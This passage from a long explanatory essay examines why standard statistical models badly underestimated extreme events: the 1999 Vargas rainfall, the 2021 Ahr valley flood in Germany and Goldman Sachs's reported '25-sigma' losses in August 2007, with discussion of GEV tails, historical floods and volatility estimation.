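| Daily data, two seasons, averaged over parameters | 130.5 | 32% |

Coles and Pericchi replaced the Gumbel distribution with the full GEV so that they could estimate the shape parameter from the data. This alone cut the return period by a factor of about 4,100, which on a log scale is 70% of the total reduction from 17.6 million years to 130.

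**Averaging over the parameters.** The usual method picks the best-fitting parameters and then calculates as if they were certain. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to every combination of parameters before the analyst looks at the data. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed record under those parameters. The resulting weights form the posterior distribution. To get the chance that next year's maximum Z exceeds a level z, the analyst averages over all the combinations:

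$$P(Z>z \mid \text{data}) = \int P(Z>z \mid \mu,\sigma,\xi)\; p(\mu,\sigma,\xi \mid \text{data})\; d\mu\, d\sigma\, d\xi$$

The predictive distribution averages over the distributions that the data leave plausible, and far out in the tail the heaviest of them dominate the average. At the invented gauge, a 400 mm day has a return period of 40 million years under one shape and 1,850 years under the other. An analyst who considers the two equally likely should average the annual probabilities, which gives a return period of about 3,700 years. Even a 5% weight on the heavier tail shortens the return period from 40 million years to about 37,000.

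For Maiquetía, averaging reduced the GEV figure from 4,280 years to 660. It reduced the Gumbel figure only to 2.17 million years, because every distribution in that average has a thin tail.

**Using more of the data.** An annual maximum discards the second-wettest day of the year, even if it was wetter than the wettest day of most other years. Coles and Pericchi instead used every day above a threshold u. For such days the model is

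$$P(X \le x) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{365.25}\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad x>u$$

where X is one day's rain. Raising this to the power 365.25 gives back the GEV for the year's maximum, so the parameters mean the same thing in both models. The gain in data can be large. In a separate analysis of the same gauge, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* uses a threshold of 27 mm, which 142 days passed in 38 years. Daily data brought the return period down to 260 years.

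The region has a wet and a dry season, and heavy rain can have different causes in each. A single distribution fitted to the whole year compromises between the two seasons' tails, but the most extreme days come mainly from the heavier one. Coles and Pericchi gave each season its own parameters and estimated the start and end of each season from the data. This halved the estimated return period again, to 130.5 years.

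The choice of seasons could have been arbitrary, so Sisson and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating the number of seasons as unknown. Based on the data from before the storm, the probability was 87% for two seasons, 12% for three and almost zero for one. The estimated return period hardly changed, at 129.6 years.

A return period of 130.5 years gives a 32% chance in 50 years if the years are independent, which matches the published figure of about one third. But uncertainty about the parameters makes the years dependent, because the same unknown tail applies to all 50. If the true annual chance were equally likely to be 1 in 65 or zero, the average would still be about 1 in 130, but the chance of at least one such day in 50 years would be only 27%. One third is therefore probably a little too high, even if the rest of the analysis is right.

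### Hurricane Mitch and Lake Managua

Sisson and colleagues also applied the first two changes to Lake Managua in Nicaragua. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch added about 4 billion cubic metres of water to the lake, more than double the previous maximum, set by tropical storm Alleta in 1982. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the annual maxima before Mitch gave such a volume a return period of about 820,000 years. The GEV reduced this to 916 years, and averaging over its parameters reduced it to 311.

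This time the data did provide evidence against the Gumbel. The GEV's estimated shape parameter was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11. By a standard likelihood test, an improvement in fit as large as the GEV's would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the Gumbel were correct. Earlier analysts had noticed that the Gumbel fitted the lake's record poorly, and had removed the smaller observations until it fitted.

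The GEV figures are rough too. The theorem behind the GEV applies to maxima over long blocks, but each annual maximum here is the largest of only 12 monthly values. Sisson and colleagues also warn that slight changes in climate could greatly alter the behaviour of hurricanes in the region.

### Testing the Gumbel habit on 169 long records

Two disasters can't show that the Gumbel distribution is a bad choice for rainfall in general, because statisticians tend to re-examine records from places where a disaster has happened. A fair test needs records chosen for some other reason.

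*Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall* (Koutsoyiannis, 2004) gives several reasons why hydrologists used the Gumbel distribution almost automatically. For most of the distributions they used for ordinary rainfall, the maximum over a block of time approaches a Gumbel distribution as the block gets very long. The Gumbel has two parameters instead of three, and the skewness needed to estimate the third is very uncertain in a short record. Gumbel maxima also fall on a straight line on a standard type of graph paper, so engineers could judge the fit by eye. Many institutions recommended or required the Gumbel, and most textbooks left out the heavy-tailed alternative.

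The theoretical reason for using the Gumbel distribution is weak. Koutsoyiannis shows that the maxima of some common distributions still differ visibly from the Gumbel form when each maximum is taken over a million events, and a place has perhaps 10 to 100 storms a year. The practical reasons for using it are unrelated to whether its tail is accurate.

Koutsoyiannis searched thousands of gauges in Europe and the United States and kept the 169 that had at least 100 years of data, or 18,065 station-years in all. Two of the three fitting methods gave a positive shape parameter at more than 90% of these gauges. The third, which is known to underestimate the shape, gave a positive value at 74%. If the true shape were zero everywhere, an unbiased method would give positive estimates at only about half the gauges.

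The shape estimates for individual gauges ranged from slightly below zero to above 0.3. To test whether chance could explain this spread, Koutsoyiannis simulated 169 records of the same lengths, all with a shape of about 0.1. The estimates from these records varied almost as widely, so the gauges could plausibly share one shape. Koutsoyiannis then divided each record by its mean, pooled the results and fitted a single distribution. Two standard methods gave a shape of 0.09 to 0.10 but underestimated the largest values. A method that gave those values more weight produced a shape of 0.15, which Koutsoyiannis recommends for long return periods.

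The simulations also help explain why the habit lasted. With 30 years of data and a true shape parameter of 0.15, one common test fails to reject the Gumbel distribution about three times in four. The choice of distribution makes little difference for return periods below about 50 years, so it would rarely have caused trouble in designing a city's drains.

This is good evidence against the Gumbel distribution as a default, though the exact value of 0.15 is less certain. Neighbouring gauges often record the same storms, so 18,065 station-years contain less information than that many independent years would. The fitting methods disagree even on the pooled data, which may mean the GEV is itself only an approximation. Koutsoyiannis had no tropical records and says they need study before the result can be extended to the tropics, though Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis later found similar results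 in a global survey.

We can also use this result to roughly check the Vargas figures. If we keep the location and scale implied by the Gumbel fit at Maiquetía and set the shape to 0.15, the return period of 410.4 mm falls from 17.6 million years to about 4,300, almost exactly what Coles and Pericchi's first change gave. An analyst could have reached this figure in 1998, before the storm, by borrowing a shape from long records elsewhere.

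### Hindsight

The step from 4,280 years to 130 is harder to defend. Coles and Pericchi kept the storm out of their data, but they knew about it when they chose the threshold and decided to separate the seasons.

Mária Süveges and Anthony Davison show in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* how much such choices matter. They fitted the tail of the December to April data, again without the storm, above two thresholds. With a threshold that 3% of days exceed, the shape was 0.27 and the return period of 410.4 mm was about 600 years. With a threshold that 1% of days exceed, the shape was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. Both models fitted the data acceptably. Theory generally favours the higher threshold, so a careful analyst in 1998 could easily have chosen it and estimated 30 million years. Coles and Pericchi used a threshold that about 4% of days exceed,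 and Süveges and Davison's plots suggest that the estimates become stable only well above that level.

But neither figure accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. The shape had a standard error of 0.14 in both fits, so a shape of 0.2 was well within two standard errors of the estimate even in the fit that gave 30 million years. Averaging over the parameters would have greatly reduced that figure, and an analyst worried about an unlucky choice of threshold would have had good reason to do it.

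We also have to allow for selection, because people study the gauges where disasters happen. Suppose the world has 10,000 independent gauges, each with 50 years of data. If a day like this had a return period of 17.6 million years at each gauge, we would expect about 0.03 such days in total. With a return period of 4,280 years, we would expect more than 100. So the storm is strong evidence against the Gumbel figure even after allowing for selection, but it doesn't show whether 4,280 years was too long.

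The risk remains uncertain even when the storm is added to the data. Adding it lowers the two-season return period from 130.5 to 69.8 years, but *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* points out that a record ending with its largest event biases the risk estimate upward. After correcting for this bias, the paper finds that the largest daily rainfall in a typical 50-year period is significantly smaller than 410.4 mm. The chance of a day that wet in 50 years was therefore probably below one half, which is consistent with one third but also with much lower figures.

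### Can a predictive distribution be too wide?

An analyst who averages over many heavy-tailed distributions will find almost any disaster plausible afterwards, and will rarely see one with an estimated return period of 17 million years. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* argues that methods that ignore uncertainty in the model and its predictions are bound to be over-optimistic about future extremes. This seems right about the usual direction of the error, but it does not show that any particular predictive distribution has the right width.

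Sisson and colleagues concede that it is easy for them to favor the Bayesian GEV, which generally gives more cautious answers, because they do not have to pay for the structures. The difference can be large. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, they used 35 years of annual maxima to estimate the 1,000-year daily rainfall, and got 312 mm from the Gumbel distribution, 609 mm from the best-fitting GEV, and about 1,400 mm from the Bayesian predictive distribution. Hydrologists told them that rainfall on this scale might be physically unrealistic. They tried capping the distribution, but advise doing so only where there is a known physical limit.

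The prior may be part of the problem. The prior used for Lake Managua gave equal weight to all parameter values. With a short record, this can leave considerable weight on tails heavier than almost any in Koutsoyiannis's 169 records. A prior based on long records from other places would probably give a narrower prediction.

Analysts can still detect a predictive distribution that is too wide, but they need data from many rain gauges. If they give an event a one-in-three chance at each of several hundred gauges and it happens at only a tenth of them, the predictions were too wide. The Vargas reanalysis covers one gauge and one storm, so it can't be tested this way.

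### Clusters of wet days

All of these return periods are for a single day's rain, but several days of rain caused the disaster. The day with 410.4 mm came between days with 120 and 290 mm, after an unusually wet fortnight. A model that treats days above the threshold as independent will badly underestimate the chance of such a sequence, even if it has the right tail for each day. It will also overstate how much information the data contain, because three wet days from one weather system are closer to one observation than to three.

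*Dragon-kings* summarises a later study by Süveges and Davison, who attribute the standard models' failure to both the tail and this clustering. They sorted the heavy rainfall since 1961 into three types of cluster whose frequencies change with the season. One type, which includes the December storm, consists of fairly long rainy periods with a heavy-tailed distribution of rainfall. The other large events came from local convection, in which storms form where warm air rises. Most of the record therefore came from a different process than the one that caused the disaster. This would also explain why *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* finds only very weak dependence between heavy rain on successive days, since there was little such dependence in most of the record.

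*Dragon-kings* classifies the storm as a dragon-king, an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from the rest. But if the storm came from the heavy tail of a type that had occurred before, it was a very large event of a known type, not a dragon-king. Haver faced the same question about the Draupner wave, and a single event can't settle it in either case. The three types come from a model fitted to data that included the storm, so the study is stronger as an explanation of the storm than as evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

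Some of the best warnings came from past events and required no tail model. In February 1951, a reported 282 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days, and El Infiernito, a station in the mountains between the airport and Caracas, recorded 529 mm. Mountain stations often receive more rain than the coast, so the El Infiernito figure can't be applied directly to the airport, but the floods and debris flows that struck the coast began in those mountains. In *Debris-flow and flooding hazards associated with the December 1999 storm*, Wieczorek, Larsen and colleagues (2001) examined the drainage basins and historical records and found that floods and debris flows of similar magnitude had happened in the region before.

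## The Ahr valley flood in Germany, 2021

On the night of 14 July 2021 the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, rose to about 10 m at the village of Altenahr. The highest level in 75 years of measurements there had been 3.7 m. The flood killed 134 people in the valley. A generalized extreme value distribution fitted to the gauge's annual peaks up to 2019 gives such a flow a return period of more than 100 million years.

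Replacing the Gumbel distribution with the full GEV removed most of the error at Maiquetía, but hydrologists already used the GEV on the Ahr, and the estimate was still badly wrong. The gauge had recorded no very large flood since 1946, and the official calculation left out the older floods, although researchers had published estimates of their size in 2014.

### How the hazard maps set an extreme flood

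LfU, the environment agency of Rhineland-Palatinate, reports in its *Jahresbericht 2021* that about 103 mm of rain fell on the Ahr's catchment in 24 hours, one and a half times the long-term monthly average. According to Roggenkamp's *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023), the Altenahr gauge stopped recording at 19:45 with the water at 5.75 m. The flood then destroyed the gauge, so nobody measured the peak flow. LfU estimates it at 750 to 1,000 cubic metres per second (m³/s), and a reconstruction from high-water marks gives 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s. The river's average flow is about 7 m³/s.

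European law requires member states to map the areas that floods of different rarity would cover. German states map a frequent flood, a 100-year flood and an extreme flood, but they define the extreme flood differently (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022, *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*). Brandenburg uses a 200-year flood and Baden-Württemberg roughly a 1,000-year flood. Lower Saxony multiplies the 100-year flow by 1.6, while Rhineland-Palatinate multiplied it by 1.26 for the Ahr.

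*A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) gives the official 100-year flow at Altenahr as 241 m³/s, which the agency had calculated from gauge readings for 1947 to 2016. Multiplying by 1.26 gives an extreme flood of about 304 m³/s, between a quarter and two fifths of the actual flow in 2021. The maps in force in 2021 dated from 2006 to 2008, so they may have been based on slightly different flows.

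Using a fixed multiplier involves a hidden assumption about how heavy the tail is. A flow 26% above the 100-year flood is very rare on a river with a thin tail, but only somewhat rarer than the 100-year flood on a river with a heavy tail. The choice of multiplier matters because emergency planners use the extreme map to decide whom to evacuate. In Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, that map showed little flooding of built-up areas, and 69 of the 134 people who died had lived in the town.

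### What 74 years of measurements implied

Vorogushyn and colleagues repeated the standard calculation with the annual peaks from 1946 to 2019. A generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution fitted them very well, with a shape parameter of 0.06, which makes it close to a Gumbel distribution. The fitted distribution gave 227 m³/s for the 100-year flood and only 322 m³/s for the 1,000-year flood. For 2021, the researchers assumed a peak of 1,090 m³/s, the same as their estimate for a flood in 1804, and calculated a return period of more than 100 million years.

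This curve also made the flood of June 1910 nearly impossible. That flood reached about 500 m³/s at Altenahr, and the curve's return period for that flow, calculated from the published figures, is nearly 40,000 years. Comparing the curve with the floods of 1804 and 1910 would have given good reason to reject it before 2021.

Part of the error arose because a 74-year record is too short to estimate the shape parameter precisely. Going by Smith and Weissman's examples, the standard error was probably about 0.07, so a shape of 0.2 was only two standard errors from the estimate. Changing the shape to 0.2, while keeping the location and scale of the Altenahr fit, cuts the return period of the 2021 flood to roughly 30,000 years. The figure of 100 million years was therefore uncertain even if the GEV was the right family of distributions.

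### Turning flood marks into flows

People in the Ahr valley had long cut marks into house walls to show how high floods reached. A mark gives only a water level, which depends on the width of the valley and on what stands in it, so researchers need to convert it into a flow. Roggenkamp and Herget (2014), in *Reconstructing peak discharges of historic floods of the River Ahr, Germany*, did this with Manning's equation, an empirical formula for flow in open channels:

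$$Q = \frac{A\,R^{2/3}\,S^{1/2}}{n}$$

Q is the flow and A is the area of the water's cross-section. R is that area divided by the length of bed and bank the water touches, S is the slope of the water surface, and n is a roughness coefficient, which is larger where bushes, walls or boulders slow the water.

Roggenkamp and Herget reconstructed the cross-section of the 1910 flood at Neuenahr from old maps, photographs and bridge plans, and divided it into strips. They left out the streets, where photographs show people standing in almost still water. The river channel had a cross-section of 99 m² and a flow speed of 4.09 m per second, which gives a discharge of 405 m³/s. The banks and the floodplain brought the total to about 590 m³/s. Plausible values for roughness, the main source of uncertainty, gave a range of 470 to 750 m³/s. They also used photographs that show a clock to work out how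 the flow rose and fell during the day.

The largest flood Vorogushyn and colleagues found struck on 21 July 1804 and killed 63 people. Its flow at the village of Dernau was about 1,210 m³/s, with a range of 940 to 1,600. No high-water mark survives at Altenahr, so they reduced the Dernau figures by 10% to estimate the flow there, based on the difference between the two places in the 1910 flood.

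Roggenkamp and Herget checked the method on two floods that the gauge had measured, in 1984 and 1988, and got flows 5% and 7% too low. Both floods were below 200 m³/s, though, so the check is only weak evidence about errors at six times that flow, when the water spreads over ground whose roughness in 1804 must partly be guessed. Even so, the lowest estimate for 1804 is more than three times the highest flow that the gauge had recorded by 2019. Roggenkamp and Herget warned in 2014 that ignoring the floods of 1804 and 1910 would lead people to underestimate the danger.

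### Extending the record to 1804

An analyst can't simply add five large old floods to 74 annual peaks, because the sample would then contain the worst years of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and none of the ordinary ones. Vorogushyn and colleagues filled the gaps with a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial records by drawing repeatedly from real data. They did the following 10,000 times:

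1. They drew a flow for each of the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 1918 and 1920 from its range of uncertainty. If the draw for one flood was near the top of its range, so were the others, because an error in judging roughness would probably affect all five alike.
2. They took the smallest of the five as a threshold, on the assumption that people would have recorded any larger flood.
3. They filled every other year before 1946 with an annual peak drawn at random from the measured ones below the threshold.
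4. They fitted a GEV to the whole series.

Starting the series in 1804 would make large floods look too frequent, since that year was chosen for its flood. To correct for this, Vorogushyn and colleagues moved the start back by the average gap between floods above the threshold. With five such floods, the gap is about 43 years, which makes the series 259 years long. A record that ends with its largest event, like the one at Maiquetía, has the same bias at the other end.

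The median shape rose from 0.06 to 0.26, which is a heavy tail, and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4.

| Quantity at Altenahr | Gauge data only | With five historical floods: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Extreme flood, 1.26 times the 100-year flood (m³/s) | 286 | 397 (339 to 460) |
| Return period of that extreme flood (years) | 419 | 221 (80 to 985) |
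| Return period of the 2021 flood (years) | over 100 million | about 8,600 (2,600 to 58,700) |

The official extreme flood, at about 304 m³/s, turns out to be smaller than the new median estimate of the 100-year flood.

Uncertainty about the flow in 2021 affects the estimated return period much less than the choice of data does. Even if the peak was only 750 m³/s, LfU's lowest figure, including the old floods shortens the estimate from about 2 million years to about 2,100, a factor of about a thousand.

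The analysis also relies less on hindsight than the one at Maiquetía. Vorogushyn and colleagues did not include the 2021 flood in the fit. The historical flows were published in 2014, the bootstrap follows a method from 2019, and since 2012 German technical guidance had recommended using historical floods. So an agency could have produced nearly the same estimate before the flood. But converting flood marks into flows takes a lot of work, and the rules for hazard maps did not explicitly require it.

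After the disaster, the state agency raised its estimate of the 100-year flow from 241 to 434 m³/s, as Ludwig and colleagues report. The agency based the new estimate on the whole period from 1804 to 2021, including the 2021 flood. Because that period begins and ends with its two largest floods, 434 m³/s may be somewhat too high.

### Do the old floods still count?

The method assumes that floods in 1804 came from the same distribution as floods today, but changes to the valley give reasons to doubt this. People have straightened much of the lower Ahr and built over almost the whole valley floor between Ahrweiler and Heimersheim. On one house in Dernau, the flood mark for 2021 is higher than the one for 1804, although the flows were similar. Roggenkamp attributes the difference to buildings that took up space where the water could once spread. Ludwig and colleagues point to the railway of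 the 1880s, whose bridges narrowed the valley below the village.

Debris also blocked bridges in 2021. Before the flood, a flow of 1,090 m³/s would have corresponded to a level of about 7.3 m at Altenahr, but the water reached 10 m. LfU estimates that the blockages added 2 to 3 m, which is consistent with the gap of about 2.7 m. These changes make old water levels a poor guide to modern ones, which is why the levels are converted into flows. The old flows are easier to compare with modern ones, though straightening a river can also change how fast a flood wave travels and how high it peaks.

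Warming of 1.2°C had also made such rainfall between 1.2 and 9 times more likely, according to an attribution study that Ludwig and colleagues cite. But even a ninefold increase would only shorten a return period of 100 million years to about 11 million, so climate change can't be the main reason the original estimate failed.

### Winter peaks and summer floods

Vorogushyn and colleagues don't fully trust their 8,600-year estimate either. Even after they added the historical floods, the largest of these, in 1804 and 1910, lie outside the fitted curve's 90% interval. Hundreds of ordinary peaks largely determine the fit, so the curve bends too little to match the few extreme ones.

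They suspect a mixed population. Most of the annual peaks at Altenahr came between November and April, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in June or July. The largest flood the gauge had measured before 2021 also came in June, in 2016. If winter and summer floods are independent, the year's largest flow stays below x only if both seasons' largest flows do:

$$F(x) = F_{\text{winter}}(x)\,F_{\text{summer}}(x)$$

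For rare floods, the annual exceedance probability is therefore nearly the sum of the two seasonal ones. If winter floods pass some level once in a million years and summer floods pass it once in 500, the return period is just under 500 years, however many winter peaks the record contains. A single GEV fitted to all the annual peaks is shaped mostly by winter floods, even though they almost never reach that level. Using annual maxima makes this worse, because in most years the winter peak is larger and the summer peak is left out of the data.

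Mushtaq (2023), in *Prediction of Extraordinarily High Floods Emerging From Heterogeneous Flow*, examined other rivers with the same pattern, where the curve of flood size against rarity bends sharply upward. Several processes generate the ordinary peaks there, and at least one of them has a heavy tail. Modelling the processes separately reproduced the bend.

The rain of July 2021 also seems to have been much less exceptional than the flood. Ludwig and colleagues compared it with about 12,500 years of simulated weather and found that rain this heavy over the surrounding region had a return period of 100 to 200 years. The areas they used were at least six times as large as the Ahr's catchment, so the rain on the Ahr itself could have been rarer. But flow can also rise faster than rainfall, and in their hydrological model, 18% more rain raised the flood's peak by 39%. Once the ground is saturated,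 a larger share of the rain runs straight into the river, which is one reason extreme floods can behave differently from ordinary ones.

This does not prove that the population is mixed. If season had nothing to do with size, and slightly fewer than half of all annual peaks came in summer, the chance that the four largest floods were all summer floods would be about 1 in 16 or slightly less. Vorogushyn and colleagues also allow that 1804 and 1910 were very rare floods that happened to fall close together. Haver could not decide between the same two explanations for the Draupner wave. For the Ahr, there are at least several extreme events and a plausible mechanism. If the population is mixed, large floods are more likely than the GEV implies. But nobody could fit a separate summer distribution with much confidence, because its tail would depend on the same few floods.

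### Fifteen centuries of sediment

Floodplain sediment preserves evidence of older floods than the marks on houses do. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports on a study of cores drilled near the village of Mayschoß. Researchers found deposits from 2021 and from at least three other floods of comparable intensity in the past 1,500 years. Two were the floods of 1804 and 1910, and the third was a previously unknown flood around the end of the fifth century. Small and moderate floods left no lasting deposits there, so the sediment records only severe floods, which the gauge record had lacked.

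Four floods in 1,500 years is one every 375 years on average. If we count every flood at least as large as that of 1910, this average fits the GEV with historical floods quite well, since that curve gives a return period of roughly 500 years for such floods, but it fits the gauge-only curve very badly.

The sediment is less informative about floods as large as those of 1804 and 2021. The researchers classed the flood of 1910 as comparable to these, although its flow was about half as great, so we can't use their measure of intensity to work out how large the fifth-century flood was. They also drilled there because of the 2021 flood, so it should not count as evidence of how common such floods are. If floods of that size come once in 8,600 years, the chance of at least one other in 1,500 years is about 16%, so the flood of 1804 alone is not very surprising. If the fifth-century flood was just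 as large, the chance of at least two others is about 1%, so 8,600 years is probably too long.

The count of four floods in the sediment may also be too low. Ludwig and colleagues report that written sources describe more than 70 floods on the Ahr since 1500, including a large one in 1601 that is not among the four. Either that flood was smaller than the chroniclers thought or its deposits have not survived.

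### Floods in similar rivers

A river with a short record and no flood marks may still resemble other rivers that have had large floods. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, using data from 8,023 European gauges with an average record of 51 years.

The researchers first looked for floods since 2000 that would have surprised local people. Each had to be far above the river's usual annual peaks and break its record, with an estimated return period at least three times that of the second-largest flood. They found 510 such floods in 498 catchments. For each flood, they then used only data from earlier years and chose similar catchments in the same climatic region. These had about the same area, average annual flood and year-to-year variability, with extreme floods left out of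 the comparison.

From these catchments they drew an envelope curve, a line just high enough that no earlier flood in the group lies above it:

$$\log q = a + b\log A$$

Here A is the catchment's area and q is the flow per square kilometre. The slope b comes from the whole climatic region, and a is the smallest value that keeps every earlier flood in the group on or below the line. The later flood stayed below its envelope in 95.5% of the catchments.

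For the Ahr, Bertola and colleagues give a flow of 0.80 m³/s per square kilometre in 2021 and an envelope of 1.57. The ten catchments that set this envelope or came closest to setting it had all had record-breaking floods before 2021. They include those of the Timiș in Romania, the Maritsa in Bulgaria and the Lot in France. The method did not need the flood of 1804, so it provides a largely separate reason to have expected a larger flood than the gauge record indicated.

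The margin for the Ahr is probably much smaller than these figures imply. The catchment covers 746 km², so 0.80 m³/s per km² corresponds to about 600 m³/s, which is below every estimate of the peak mentioned above. The database mixes daily averages with momentary peaks, which may explain the difference. The 1,090 m³/s that Vorogushyn and colleagues assumed is 1.46 m³/s per km², just under the envelope, and 1,200 m³/s would be slightly over it. If many of the other floods in the database are daily averages too, the envelope may be too low.

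The 95.5% also needs careful interpretation, because a high enough envelope will cover almost any flood. At least 86% of the 510 floods reached less than three quarters of their envelope. Adding catchments to a group can raise its envelope but never lower it, so it can improve the score without making the prediction more precise. An envelope also has no return period, so an engineer can't use it to weigh the cost of a higher wall against the damage the wall would prevent. Bertola and colleagues say that envelopes are generally too high for designing most flood defences, but recommend them for civil protection plans and for testing the safety of very large dams.

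Emergency planners mainly need to know which streets could flood, so they can work without a return period. Vorogushyn and colleagues ran the estimated flow of the 1804 flood through a computer model of the modern valley, and the simulated flood area was close to the area surveyors mapped in 2021. They propose that hazard maps show a 1,000-year flood as the extreme case, along with the outline of the largest reliably documented flood. They concede that nobody can know whether such a map would have changed what happened on the night of the 2021 flood.

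## The "25-standard-deviation" losses of August 2007

On 13 August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of its hedge funds had reportedly lost more than 30% of its value the week before. Under a normal distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations should not happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. A heavy-tailed distribution makes one such loss merely rare, but it doesn't explain several in a row. The investors who relied on the models probably caused these extremes themselves, by holding similar positions and selling them at the same time, whereas the analysts on the Ahr and at Maiquetía had no part in causing the extremes they misjudged.

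### Losses while the market rose

The managers of Goldman's fund chose stocks with statistical models. Many such funds are market-neutral, meaning that their managers buy hundreds of stocks and sell short (borrow and sell) an equal value of others, so that gains and losses from general market movements should roughly cancel out. By the following week, the press had reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable of these funds. According to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*, Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion of new equity into the Goldman fund, and Viniar insisted that this was not a rescue.

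Salmon (2007) objected in *One Question for David Viniar* that markets had been volatile, but not that volatile. The indexes support this. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and fell by almost 3% on Thursday. But the funds lost money on price differences between the stocks they had bought and those they had sold short, and a general index largely hides these differences.

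Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day the investor buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, betting that prices will partly reverse. Applied to more than 3,600 American stocks, the strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

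Real funds magnified such returns with borrowed money. The strategy had become much less profitable since 1998, and Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund needed positions worth nearly eight times its capital to match the 1998 return. With that much leverage, the strategy would have lost about 27% in three days.

### One move of 25 standard deviations

The standard deviation, which traders call sigma, measures how far daily returns typically fall from their average. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often losses of various sizes should occur if returns follow a normal distribution and a year has 250 trading days. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation.

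| Loss of at least | Normal: once in | Student's t: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 days | 42 days |
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 4 years |
| 7 sigma | 3 billion years | 14 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 55 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 2,100 years |

Far out in the tail, the chance that a scaled Student loss X exceeds k standard deviations is close to

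$$P(X>k) \approx \frac{3}{4k^4}$$

so doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by only 16. For 25 sigma, the formula gives about 1.9 in a million. The two distributions are almost indistinguishable at 2 sigma, where an analyst has plenty of data.

Some commentators had estimated that a 25-sigma event happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues rightly point out that under a normal distribution this is wrong by 130 powers of ten. But they also dismiss heavy tails as irrelevant, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference. Using Student's t moves it almost 132 places, which turns an effectively impossible loss into one that some large fund somewhere might well suffer within a working lifetime.

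An enormous sigma count is therefore a reason to doubt the distribution. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument with Bayes' rule, using the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which its partners described as a 10-sigma event. Suppose an analyst begins a billion times more confident in the normal distribution than in Student's t. A 10-sigma loss is about 10¹⁹ times more probable under Student's t, so after one such loss the analyst should favour Student's t by about ten billion to one. Finance executives continued to describe market moves this way after August 2007. Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* reports that Viniar's successor called a jump in the Swiss franc in January 2015 a move of 20-plus standard deviations.

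A sigma count implies very little about probability unless you assume a distribution. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) looks for upper limits on the chance of a market crash that hold whichever model is right. One classical limit, Cantelli's inequality, needs only the mean and standard deviation, and caps the chance of a return at least k standard deviations below the mean at 1/(1 + k²). For 25 sigma that is 1 in 626, or once in about two and a half years of trading days. This cap is far too loose to use as an estimate, but the whole difference between two and a half years and 10¹³⁵ years comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

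### Several days in a row

If days are independent, the heavier tail still doesn't make Viniar's statement plausible. Under Student's t, two 25-sigma losses on consecutive days should happen about once in a billion years, and three in a row about once in 600 trillion years.

But daily market returns are not independent. *Critical Market Crashes* lists the 14 largest unbroken runs of losses in the Dow Jones index of American stocks during the twentieth century. Nine lasted four days or more. The largest run, in October 1987, began with falls of 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6% before the crash of 22.6% on the fourth day.

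Such runs occur partly because volatility changes. The standard deviation of Khandani and Lo's strategy was 0.52% a day in 2006, but 1.68% in 2000. Using the 2006 figure, the three-day loss in August 2007 was 7.6 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 800 billion years. The same loss was only 2.4 standard deviations using the 2000 figure, or about once in 15 months. The number of standard deviations therefore depends heavily on which period the analyst uses to estimate volatility.

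Many banks update their estimate of the standard deviation daily. A common rule sets tomorrow's variance at 94% of today's estimated variance plus 6% of the square of today's return. Here is the simulated strategy's week with a standard deviation fixed at 0.52%, and with one that starts at 0.52% on Monday and then follows this rule.

| Day in August 2007 | Return | Fixed standard deviation | Updated daily |
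|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −2.2 sigma | −2.2 sigma |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −5.4 sigma | −4.9 sigma |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −5.5 sigma | −3.2 sigma |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +11.4 sigma | +5.3 sigma |

Updating the standard deviation makes Thursday's loss much less surprising but Wednesday's only slightly less so, because the days before had been calm. It also gives reason to doubt Viniar's description. After one 25-sigma loss, the rule would raise the standard deviation about sixfold, so a second loss of the same size would be only 4 sigma. Either the losses grew enormously from day to day, or Goldman was measuring them against a standard deviation that barely changed.

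No daily loss in the simulation comes close to 25 standard deviations, with or without leverage, because leverage multiplies ordinary swings as much as losses. Goldman's portfolio may have been quite different from the simulated one, but the figure probably reflects how Goldman estimated the standard deviation more than how extreme the week was.

### Many funds with the same stocks

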